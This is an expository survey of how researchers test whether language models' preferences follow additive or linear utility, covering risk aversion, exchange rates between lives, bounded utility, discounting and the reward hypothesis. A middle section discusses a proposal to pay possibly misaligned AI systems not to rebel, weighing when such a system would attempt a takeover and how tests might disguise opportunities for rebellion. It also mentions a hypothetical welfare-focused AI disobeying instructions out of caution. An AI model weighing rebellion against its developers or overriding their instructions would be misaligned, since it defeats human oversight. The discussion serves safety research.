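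Two other studies did report attributes whose effects depended on each other. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had language models choose among five hotels and found that a high guest rating mattered more when it rested on many reviews. They found no such interaction between the number of reviews and their recency. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that price had somewhat less effect on language models' product choices when the products' ratings also differed, and took this as a sign of hierarchical decision rules.

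Both studies measured effects mainly in percentage points of choice probability, a scale on which attributes can appear to interact even when their utilities simply add up. Suppose a hotel and its four competitors each start with a utility of 0, and a good rating and a large number of reviews each add 1 to the hotel's utility. In the five-option version of Bradley and Terry's model, the hotel's chance of being chosen is 20% with neither advantage, 40% with one and 65% with both. The good rating adds about 20 points when there are few reviews and 24 when there are many, though it adds 1 to the hotel's utility in both cases.

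With two products, the effect can go the other way. A price advantage worth 1 unit of utility raises the choice rate from 50% to 73% if the products are otherwise equal, but only from 88% to 95% if the cheaper one is already ahead by 2 units. So neither study's result is strong evidence against additive utility. The hotel study has another weakness. Eight of the eleven language models retested each made the same choices in every repetition, which is surprising at a setting meant to produce varied answers.

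Researchers could separate these explanations by offering every combination of two attributes' levels and fitting utilities with and without an interaction term. If the term improves predictions for combinations left out of the fit, simple addition is probably wrong for the scale in use. A change of scale can turn a product into a sum, so researchers would also need to test additive independence with choices between coin-flip gambles. None of these studies of language models' choices used such gambles.

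## Testing whether value grows in proportion to quantity

An agent can add up separate scores for each attribute and still value the tenth unit of a good less than the first. Its utility is linear in quantity only if every further unit adds the same amount. Anyone who knows the value of one saved hour, dollar or life can then multiply to get the value of a million, whereas with nonlinear utility they would also need to know how the value of each further unit changes with quantity.

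### Reading the curve from gambles

An agent is risk-neutral in a good if it is indifferent between any gamble over that good and receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. It is risk-averse if it prefers the certain payoff. If the agent maximises expected utility, risk neutrality means that its utility is linear in the quantity of the good, and risk aversion means that each additional unit adds less utility than the one before (diminishing marginal utility).

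Researchers can find an agent's utility curve by having it choose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, and varying the amount until the agent is indifferent. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between them has a utility of 0.5. The certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $0 and that amount has a utility of 0.25, and the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between that amount and $100 has a utility of 0.75.

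| Coin flip | Risk-neutral agent | Cramer's square-root agent | Agent with linear utility and w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $0 or the first answer | $25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| The first answer or $100 | $75 | $56.25 | $43.75 |

The last column describes an agent of Yaari's type, which gives the better side of a coin flip a weight of only 0.25. A researcher who asked just the first two questions would mistake this agent for Cramer's, but their answers to the third question differ.

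*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured language models' certainty equivalents for a coin flip that paid 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens had no use outside the game. The models chose between the flip and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, in whole numbers, so a risk-neutral model that turns down 9 tokens and accepts 10 scores about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 9.29 and GPT-5.6 9.49.

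This trend probably arises because newer models calculate the average payoff. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. A calculation also gives the same answer regardless of the question's wording. Most rewordings had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but they moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by up to about 0.9 tokens.

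So the newer models maximise the number in the question, which is weaker evidence that they value any real good in proportion to its amount. Some models also chose differently depending on who received the tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it played for itself and 7.98 when it played for a human, and Kimi K3's was 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. For Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, the measured curve probably reflects a guess about what people want.

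Value can also change abruptly at a threshold instead of following a smooth curve. In more realistic scenarios, Mikaelson and colleagues found that models avoided gambles when a low result would close a bridge or lead regulators to seize a bank. Rewording these scenarios hardly changed the choices. If an agent treats such a threshold as one that must never be crossed, it isn't risk-neutral, and no smooth utility curve describes its preferences. A test with tokens wouldn't reveal this.

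### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* studied quantity without using gambles. The researchers had language models compare outcomes that each consisted of some number of units of a good, such as lives in a particular country. They fitted a utility to each outcome, and then a curve to each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, b is the utility of a single unit, and a is the slope, which sets how much utility rises when the quantity doubles. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so utility is far from linear in the number of lives. The curve fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, though the researchers left out goods that it fitted badly.

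"Utility Engineering" then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. The model also valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

Whether one number can describe such a trade depends on the slopes. American and Japanese lives have equal utility when a(US) ln(N(US)) + b(US) = a(J) ln(N(J)) + b(J). Solving for the number of American lives gives:

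N(US) = k × N(J)^(a(J)/a(US)), where k = e^((b(J) − b(US))/a(US))

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent is 1 and the exchange rate is k at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives. The table shows how many American lives equal each Japanese life in value in three invented cases where the rate starts at ten to one.

| Japanese lives | Equal slopes | US slope 0.8 times Japan's | US slope 1.25 times Japan's |
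|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 178 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the preference for Japanese lives disappears at 100,000 and reverses above that. A published rate of ten to one therefore applies to all quantities only if GPT-4o's slopes for the two countries are equal. If the slopes differ, readers need both curves to know which quantities the rate applies to.

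The rates are also sensitive to small errors, because the difference in utility appears in an exponent. If the slope is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in one country's utility changes the rate by a factor of about 1.65.

The curve's shape may also be an artefact of noise. A model may pick 20 lives over 10 about as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000 because the two comparisons are equally easy. A gamble would test this. Suppose a model can either save 110 people for sure or flip a coin that decides whether it saves 50 or 200. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of lives saved values the flip the same as saving 100 people for sure, so it takes the sure option. An agent whose utility is linear in lives saved values the flip at 125, so it takes the gamble.

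*Utility Engineering* also goes beyond the evidence when it says that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the prompt didn't present the options as a trade-off.

### Whether n worlds are worth n times one

Most people accept that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, but it is less obvious that an extra life matters less when many other people are alive. Under the Linear Utility Hypothesis, the value that one more person's experiences add does not depend on the state of the rest of the universe. So if a planet where people live for a while is better than nothing by 1 unit of utility, n copies of it are better than nothing by n units.

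The hypothesis appeals to people partly because a rescued person benefits just as much no matter how many others are rescued. It doesn't follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which allow utility to be any function of the number of lives.

One argument that value should grow nearly in proportion to quantity is that any agent can change only a small part of the total, and every smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose the world's population is 8 billion and an agent's utility is the logarithm of that population. Saving 1,000 people then adds 1,000 times as much utility as saving one, to within about one part in 16 million. By the same reasoning, someone who would pay $10 to save 2,000 birds should pay about $100 to save 20,000, because either number is a tiny fraction of all birds.

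This argument requires utility to depend on the world's total. The curves in *Utility Engineering* depend on the number in the question, and a logarithm of that number already bends between the first life and the second. The argument also fails for choices that affect everything, and those are the choices for which the hypothesis has its strangest consequences. Consider two options:

- Humanity grows into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives.
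- With a 10% chance, humanity grows into a civilisation of 10¹⁰² such people. Otherwise, it goes extinct now.

The second option yields an average of 10¹⁰¹ happy lives, so an agent whose utility is linear in lives considers it ten times as good as the first, but almost everyone would choose the first. The example doesn't involve a tiny probability, and its larger prize is only a hundred times the smaller one.

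A defender of the hypothesis can reply that intuition is a poor guide here because nobody can picture the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰² people. That may be a good reply if the question is what people ought to value. But if a utility function is supposed to describe people's actual preferences, their choice counts against linearity even if they made it because they couldn't picture the numbers.

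### Pascal's mugging and bounded utility

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises to save an enormous number of lives in return for $5. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10³⁰ that this is true, and that $5 would otherwise save a thousandth of a life through a charity. If your utility is linear in lives, you should pay if the stranger promises to save more than 10²⁷ lives. If you think the larger claim is less likely, the stranger can name an even larger number. Paying stops making sense only if the probability you assign falls at least as fast as the number rises.

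The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has discussed a rule called the leverage penalty, which would make the probability fall that fast. If one person can decide the fate of n people, a randomly chosen person has only a 1 in n chance of being the one who decides. The probability that you are that person should therefore fall in proportion to n, which cancels the growth in the prize.

One problem with the penalty is that most people don't really apply it. Suppose the mugger tears a hole in the sky and shows you the n people. Most people would then start to believe the story. But if n is large enough, someone who had applied the penalty would still be certain that it was a hallucination, since even a very unlikely hallucination would be more probable than the one-in-n chance the penalty gives the claim. People who would change their minds can't have given the claim such a low probability.

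The other problem is that the mugger can change the story so that the penalty no longer applies. Suppose there are n copies of you, and the mugger will kill all the others if the one he approaches refuses to pay. It is no coincidence that you are the one deciding, because everyone affected is you. If you choose a policy for all your copies in advance, the stakes grow with n and the penalty doesn't offset them.

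A more direct answer is that utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility can exceed some fixed ceiling. For any given sacrifice, an agent with bounded utility will refuse if the probability of the prize is below some threshold, however large the prize. An agent with unbounded utility has no such threshold, because at any nonzero probability some prize is large enough to justify the sacrifice. So anyone who gives the mugger's promise a fixed, nonzero chance of being true, but would refuse however much the mugger promised, is choosing as if their utility were bounded.

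Bounded utility functions have problems too. Near the upper bound, saving another billion lives adds almost no utility. A lower bound can have worse implications. Suppose a coin flip gives you one happy day on heads and tortures everyone for a trillion days on tails. If a trillion days of torture is already close to the lower bound, some agents with bounded utility would agree to make the torture eternal in exchange for a second happy day on heads.

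The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of ranking such gambles, not only expected utility, must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless agent gives up a guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid agent refuses gambles that seem obviously good, such as trading a very slightly lower chance of winning for a vastly larger prize.

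The argument starts with a guaranteed happy life. Each step multiplies the prize by an enormous number and the chance of winning it by 0.999. An agent that isn't timid prefers each new gamble to the one before. After 10,000 steps, the chance of winning is about 1 in 22,000, and more steps can make it arbitrarily small. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers this long shot to the guaranteed happy life, so it is reckless.

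An agent whose utility is linear in lives is reckless, while one whose utility has a ceiling is timid. If an agent with such a ceiling already has 99.95% of the utility it could ever have, it won't trade that for a 99.9% chance of any prize. An agent that ignores every probability below some threshold is also timid, because it turns down a vastly larger prize whenever the chance of winning falls just under the threshold.

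### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

A more technical problem with unbounded utility is that someone can always design a game whose prizes grow fast enough to make the expected utility infinite. Cramer's square root gives the St. Petersburg ticket a finite value, but if the game pays 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ, the square root of the prize is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite again.

Expected utility can't rank lotteries sensibly when it is infinite. Suppose one ticket gives a utility of 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, and a second ticket gives one unit more in every case. The second ticket is better whatever happens, but both have infinite expected utility, so they rank equally. A one-in-a-million chance of getting a ticket also ranks as highly as the ticket itself.

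The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this contradiction because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so it does not determine how an agent with unbounded utility ranks the two tickets. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. It also covers lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, but the utilities it yields are always bounded. Without the axiom that forces this bound, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent ranks infinite lotteries by expected utility.

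If an agent takes every remote possibility seriously, almost any action has infinitely many possible results, so the restriction to finite lotteries matters in practice. An agent with unbounded utility can still use the formula if it excludes lotteries whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, but it needs another rule for those.

### Giving AI systems a ceiling

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have bounded utility, so that money, computing power and other resources have sharply diminishing value for them. Developers could then pay a system not to rebel if it turned out to have goals they didn't intend.

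Suppose such a system estimates that a rebellion has a 50% chance of gaining it everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, it values rebelling as much as owning half of everything. To dissuade it, the developers would have to offer more than half, even if it trusted them completely. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 98%.

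Forethought instead suggests aiming for a utility function such as:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars. Having no money has a utility of 0, and no amount of wealth has a utility above 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a 51% chance of receiving x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) is below 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18, and an offer of $394 is enough.

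The table shows the smallest sufficient offer at different levels of trust, including for an agent with square-root utility.

| Chance of payment | Linear utility | Square-root utility | u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Over 50% of everything | Over 25% of everything | $70 |
| 90% | Over 56% | Over 31% | $82 |
| 60% | Over 83% | Over 69% | $180 |
| 51% | Over 98% | Over 96% | $394 |

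Diminishing marginal utility alone barely lowers the price when trust is low, as the square-root column shows. The price is small because utility has a ceiling. At a 10% annual discount rate, $394 is worth about 10 cents a day.

The 0.01 in the formula is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and developers aiming for it could miss by a wide margin. If the coefficient is 0.000001, the required payment is $3.94 million, which Forethought argues could still be economical for a very capable system. Too high a coefficient creates a different danger, because above about 0.07 the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

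Another advantage of the exponential form is that the system's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. With Cramer's square-root utility, an agent values a coin flip for $100 at $25 if it has nothing, but at about $49.94 if it already has $10,000. An AI system with this utility would therefore become more willing to gamble as it was paid.

### Objections to the proposal

No payment is large enough if the system thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as being paid. A very powerful system might be almost sure of success. Forethought accepts this but replies that weaker systems will come first and will have reasons to doubt they would succeed, since an apparent opportunity to rebel could be a test. Developers could pay these systems to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe. The reply is reasonable, but it means the proposal offers only temporary protection,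 and its value depends on how well developers use the time.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that if cautious systems rebel only when they are sure to win, people will never see the failed attempts that might have warned them. MacAskill replied that a system that reveals its misalignment in return for payment would give a similar warning without the damage.

The formula also puts an upper limit on utility but no lower limit, so it gives large losses enormous weight. With a coefficient of 0.01, an agent that has $7,000 would pay $5 to remove a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing $6,700. A mugger couldn't sway this agent by promising it a fortune, but could still do so with a threat. Forethought discusses a similar problem with an AI system that cares only about human welfare, which might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Forethought advises companies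 not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare.

Such caution could make a system less useful to a company that wants it to take sensible risks. The proposed solution is to pay the system in a way that rewards those risks, as investment funds do with cautious traders.

The best-supported objection is that training may not carry over to high stakes. Developers can train a system on small gambles but can't safely give it a real chance to seize everything. Forethought argues that risk aversion is more likely to carry over than most goals, because the formula is simple and many degrees of risk aversion would be enough. It also points out that developers can train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000.

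Measurements of current models show why small gambles may be a poor guide. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models coin flips with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each flip paid either half or one and a half times its average. The table shows how far the models' certainty equivalents fell below the average payoff, alongside the predictions of three utility functions for agents that start with no wealth.

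| Model or utility function | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Square root | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logarithm | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 1.2% | 50% |

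The Claude, Gemini and GPT models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so neither the square root nor the logarithm fits them. Their caution also grew much more slowly than the exponential formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol looked perfectly risk-neutral in the test with tokens, so a test at one scale wouldn't have predicted its choices at another.

The cause of this caution is unclear. The models may be copying people, who also tend to avoid risk more when the stakes are high. Safety training may contribute too. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically made them more risk-averse.

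In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices between gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose the cautious option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on worked examples. Other training methods reached 39% to 52%. Despite this large improvement, the best-trained model still chose the risky option, the equivalent of rebellion, in nearly a third of cases. That isn't safe, and Zhang and colleagues don't consider the result a reliable failsafe. The gambles were also hypothetical, so the model had nothing to gain by rebelling.

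In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, including the exponential formula, and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if they had been given one, instead of training them on gambles. They then changed the test format, for example by having the model act through a software tool or by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on gambles. With Gemma, training on gambles worked at least as well.

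A model can choose cautiously without having learned the intended curve. Dhoot and colleagues therefore also used gambles close to the point where the target agent would be indifferent, such as a coin flip for $100, which that agent values at $38. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one. As a side effect of the training, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

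## Testing whether value adds up over time

An agent that acts in a series of steps has to value whole sequences of events. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, usually assumes that the value of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, which are numbers the system receives after each step. Training pushes the system towards behaviour with a higher expected total. In the standard version, the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step, and the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards.

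In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising a total of numbers attached to single steps. Researchers call this claim the reward hypothesis. If it is true, a designer can express any goal by choosing those numbers.

### Which preferences a sum of rewards can represent

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what the hypothesis requires. Its theorem concerns lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility, but that utility need not be related to the history's individual steps. The paper adds a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to relate them.

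Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a step that could come before either. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, which depends on t but not on A or B. To state this without mentioning utilities, the axiom says that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone
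- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone

Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a γ of 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and t followed by B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The first lottery is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 4, and the second is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 10. Both come to about 5.33.

An agent satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utilities follow this rule, where h is whatever comes after t:

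u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every step, this is the usual discounted sum.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a more intuitive condition, that preferences are memoryless. This means the way an agent reached its current state never affects which future it prefers. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this condition implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so it isn't always a discount.

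For example, suppose that winning a user's trust is worth 1 to a chatbot and doubles the value of whatever comes next. If the next answer is worth 3 on its own, the total is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, so winning trust adds 4. If the next answer is worth 10, winning trust adds 11. No fixed reward for winning trust can account for both increases, even though the chatbot ranks the answers the same way with or without trust.

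To remove the multiplier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. It extends memorylessness to lotteries that share a past in only one of their branches. One consequence is easy to test with two coin flips:

- The first gives trust followed by the answer, or nothing.
- The second gives trust alone, or the answer alone.

An agent that adds up rewards is indifferent between the flips, but the chatbot in the example values the first at 3.5 and the second at 2. This is the same coin-flip test used for attributes, applied to steps instead of accuracy and clarity.

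### Bringing coffee exactly once

Suppose a robot has two chances to bring someone coffee, and the person wants exactly one cup. Let b be the reward for a step in which the robot brings coffee, and n the reward for a step in which it doesn't.

| Coffee at | Total without discounting | Total with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | b + n | b + γn |
| Second step only | n + b | n + γb |
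| Both steps | b + b | b + γb |
| Neither step | n + n | n + γn |

Without discounting, one cup beats two only if n is greater than b, and one cup beats none only if b is greater than n, which is a contradiction. Discounting doesn't remove it. Coffee at just the first step beats coffee at both steps only if γn is greater than γb, which again requires n to be greater than b, and it beats no coffee only if b is greater than n.

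A multiplier for each step fails too, because the person's preferences aren't memoryless. They want coffee at the second step only if they didn't get a cup at the first. Letting the rewards differ between the two steps can make the robot bring coffee at the first step and not the second. But it can't give both ways of bringing one cup a higher total than both two cups and none, because the totals for the two one-cup options add up to the same amount as the totals for two cups and none.

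The designer can fix this by having the state record whether the robot has already brought coffee. The reward can then be 1 for the first cup, −1 for a second and 0 for a step without coffee. With a γ of 0.9, the discounted total is 1 for coffee at the first step only, 0.9 for coffee at the second step only, 0.1 for two cups and 0 for no coffee. One cup at either step therefore ranks above both two cups and none.

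Adding one yes-or-no record to the state doubles the number of states. Adding records for twenty such chores multiplies it by more than a million, and a system that learns about each state separately would need far more experience. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings about, and that these rewards add up for any agent that satisfies the four original axioms. But computing them can require a complete memory, which a real system may not have.

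This version of the hypothesis also rules out very little. If the state may contain anything, every expected-utility agent's preferences can be represented by a sum of rewards, and no choice between sequences could be evidence against additivity. Researchers who want to test additivity over time therefore have to specify what the state contains before they look at the choices.

A designer can often use a reward machine, which tracks a few facts about the past instead of the whole history and changes the reward accordingly. For the coffee task, it needs to track only whether a cup has arrived. Alternatively, the designer can write the goal as a formula in temporal logic, such as "coffee arrives at some point and never again", and have the system maximise the chance that the formula comes true. But a formula is only true or false, so it can't rank one successful run above another.

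In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to specify an objective, including reward machines and temporal logic. They proved that each of these two can express a task that the other can't, and they suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are too hard to optimise in general. Many methods for learning rewards from people, including reward models trained on comparisons, assume that a Markov reward is expressive enough.

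### Living the same year again

Adding up rewards also has strange implications for a whole life. Suppose someone has ten years left, worth 7 each on average, and the coming year will be the best of them, worth 9. They can either live the ten years normally or live the coming year ten times, losing all memory of it each time. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, repeating the year is better, because it totals 90 instead of 70. Discounting later years can't reverse this, because the repeated year is always worth at least as much as the year it replaces.

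Almost everyone would presumably choose the normal life. A dislike of having their memory erased may be part of the reason, but it seems unlikely to be all of it. People also want to finish projects, watch children grow up and build on what they learned earlier. These all depend on how one year relates to another, so assigning a number to each year separately leaves them out.

As with the coffee, someone defending the sum can add a record to the state and give the year a lower reward each time it recurs. Here the record has to be kept outside the person, because the person can't tell the fifth repetition from the first. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that an agent can work out from its own observations from rewards supplied by a designer who observes more than the agent does. Such a designer could count the repetitions, so the example is compatible with a sum of rewards, but it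 is a strong argument against a sum of experiences valued one at a time.

### What a richer state cannot repair

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that researchers often take the reward hypothesis for granted without noticing what its axioms exclude. The completeness axiom excludes goals that involve incommensurable values, and the independence axiom excludes attitudes to risk like those in the Allais pairs. Abel et al. don't want to abandon rewards, but they urge researchers to consider other ways of describing goals.

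The usual defence is that a richer state can handle the awkward cases. This works well for preferences that depend on the past, and for some kinds of caution. Suppose an agent randomly receives 0 or 1, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1, and dislikes variation in its total so much that it wants the total to be 1 every time. It must choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if the state records the first result. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a more general version of this approach, in which the state includes a running total and the goal can be to keep that total within a range.

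The defence does not help defend completeness. If someone has no preference between a free life and a secure one, a more detailed record of either life won't give them a preference.

It also fails when a goal concerns an average over many possible runs, because no single run contains that average. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the expected number of complaints per day is at most 1. A fast day brings 10 deliveries and 2 complaints, and a slow day brings 4 deliveries and none. The company prefers a certain slow day to a certain fast day, because the fast day would break its limit on complaints. But it prefers a coin flip between the two to a certain slow day, because the coin flip averages 7 deliveries and 1 complaint. These preferences violate independence, and recording more about each day would not change that. Bowling and colleagues use a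 similar case to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

### Discounting and changes of mind

With a constant discount factor, value shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of delay, so it falls exponentially. People's choices often fit a hyperbolic curve better. On that curve, an amount A after a delay of d is worth A/(1 + kd), so value falls steeply at first and then levels off.

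An agent with a hyperbolic curve can reverse its choice as time passes. Suppose k is 0.1 per month and the agent can have $100 now or $108 in a month. The later sum is worth 108/1.1, or about $98, so the agent takes the $100. If both sums are a year further away, they are worth about $45 and $47, so the agent prefers to wait for the $108. Once the year has passed, it switches to the $100. It might pay in advance to commit itself to waiting. An agent with an exponential curve would make the same choice at both times.

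The hyperbolic agent still adds up weighted rewards whenever it makes a choice. But it violates memorylessness, because adding a year's wait before both options reverses its preference. If its weights depended on calendar dates rather than delays, it would keep to its plan. A single round of questions can't distinguish these two kinds of weighting.

*Utility Engineering* asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one month to five years. For each delay, the researchers estimated the amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the main analysis left out the others.

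Newer models show less of this pattern. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched their choices. Under exponential discounting, the rate would be the same at every delay. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
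| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus appear to discount almost exponentially, but their discounting is so mild that exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart. A hyperbolic curve that matches GPT-5's rate at five years would give a rate of about 5.5% at one month, close to the observed 5.4%. With either curve, GPT-5 would rarely reverse its preferences as time passed. GPT-4o probably discounted much more steeply in *Utility Engineering*, since otherwise the exponential curve would have fitted well there too.

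Neither an exponential nor a simple hyperbolic curve fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview's discounting. A hyperbolic curve that matches its discount rate at five years would imply a rate of about 11% at one month, less than half the observed rate. *EconEvals* suggests that models may subtract a fixed amount for any delay, regardless of its length. In one trial, Gemini turned down $105 in a month and explained that the extra $5 wasn't worth the trouble of tracking the payment.

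None of these rates measures how much a model discounts value itself. Someone who can earn 5% interest should be indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year even if they care equally about both years. A model that gives sensible financial advice would answer the same way, and most of the newer models' rates are close to what a saver might earn.

Models may also give some hyperbolic answers because they are imitating people. In a transcript from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose the 20 cents when the earlier amount was reduced to 16. That implies an annual interest rate of roughly 280% to 390%. When asked to explain, the model cited hyperbolic discounting as a common human pattern.

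Smaller models may not have a stable discount curve. When Tak and colleagues varied the delay and the extra money for waiting, most of their models' choices didn't shift steadily in the expected direction. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, but reasoning before answering made a 4B model less patient and an 8B model more patient. The paper leaves open whether the hyperbolic form fits language models.

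Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, while leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the smaller one at least 95% of the time. If a model fails this test, its choices between dates are weak evidence of how patient it is.

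### Choices that unfold in steps

Questions about two dated payments don't show whether a model adds up rewards along the way. *Utility Engineering* came closer to testing this with 20 two-step scenarios, in which each of two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a starting situation more closely matched the value implied by its likely endings. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. This is evidence that larger models value some situations for what they lead to. But the researchers fitted rewards only for the endings, so the experiment didn't test whether models add up rewards from several steps.

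In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted utilities to language models' moves in three repeated games about shared resources. A model that takes a quick gain may discount the future, or it may not have planned ahead. They therefore estimated a discount factor jointly with sources of error, including the chance that the model looked only one step ahead. This predicted new moves better than assuming perfect planning did. Preferences about money, fairness and the environment, measured with separate questions, did not reliably predict play, so a discount rate measured with questions about payments may not either.

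To test additivity directly, researchers could offer the model coin flips between sequences of outcomes that have no price, such as one or two visits from a friend. They could then set the same choice at a later date, tell the model that the date had arrived, and check whether it chose differently.

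## Fitting a reward as a weighted sum of learned features

Researchers who test for linearity check whether a weighted sum fits an agent's choices, but companies that train chatbots usually assume that one does. Their reward models multiply each of a network's internal features by a weight and add up the results, so every response gets a score even if people's choices don't fit on a single scale. This assumption rules out more or fewer preferences depending on the features.

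### From hand-picked features to learned ones

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, used a linear approximation of the reward for problems with too many states to list.

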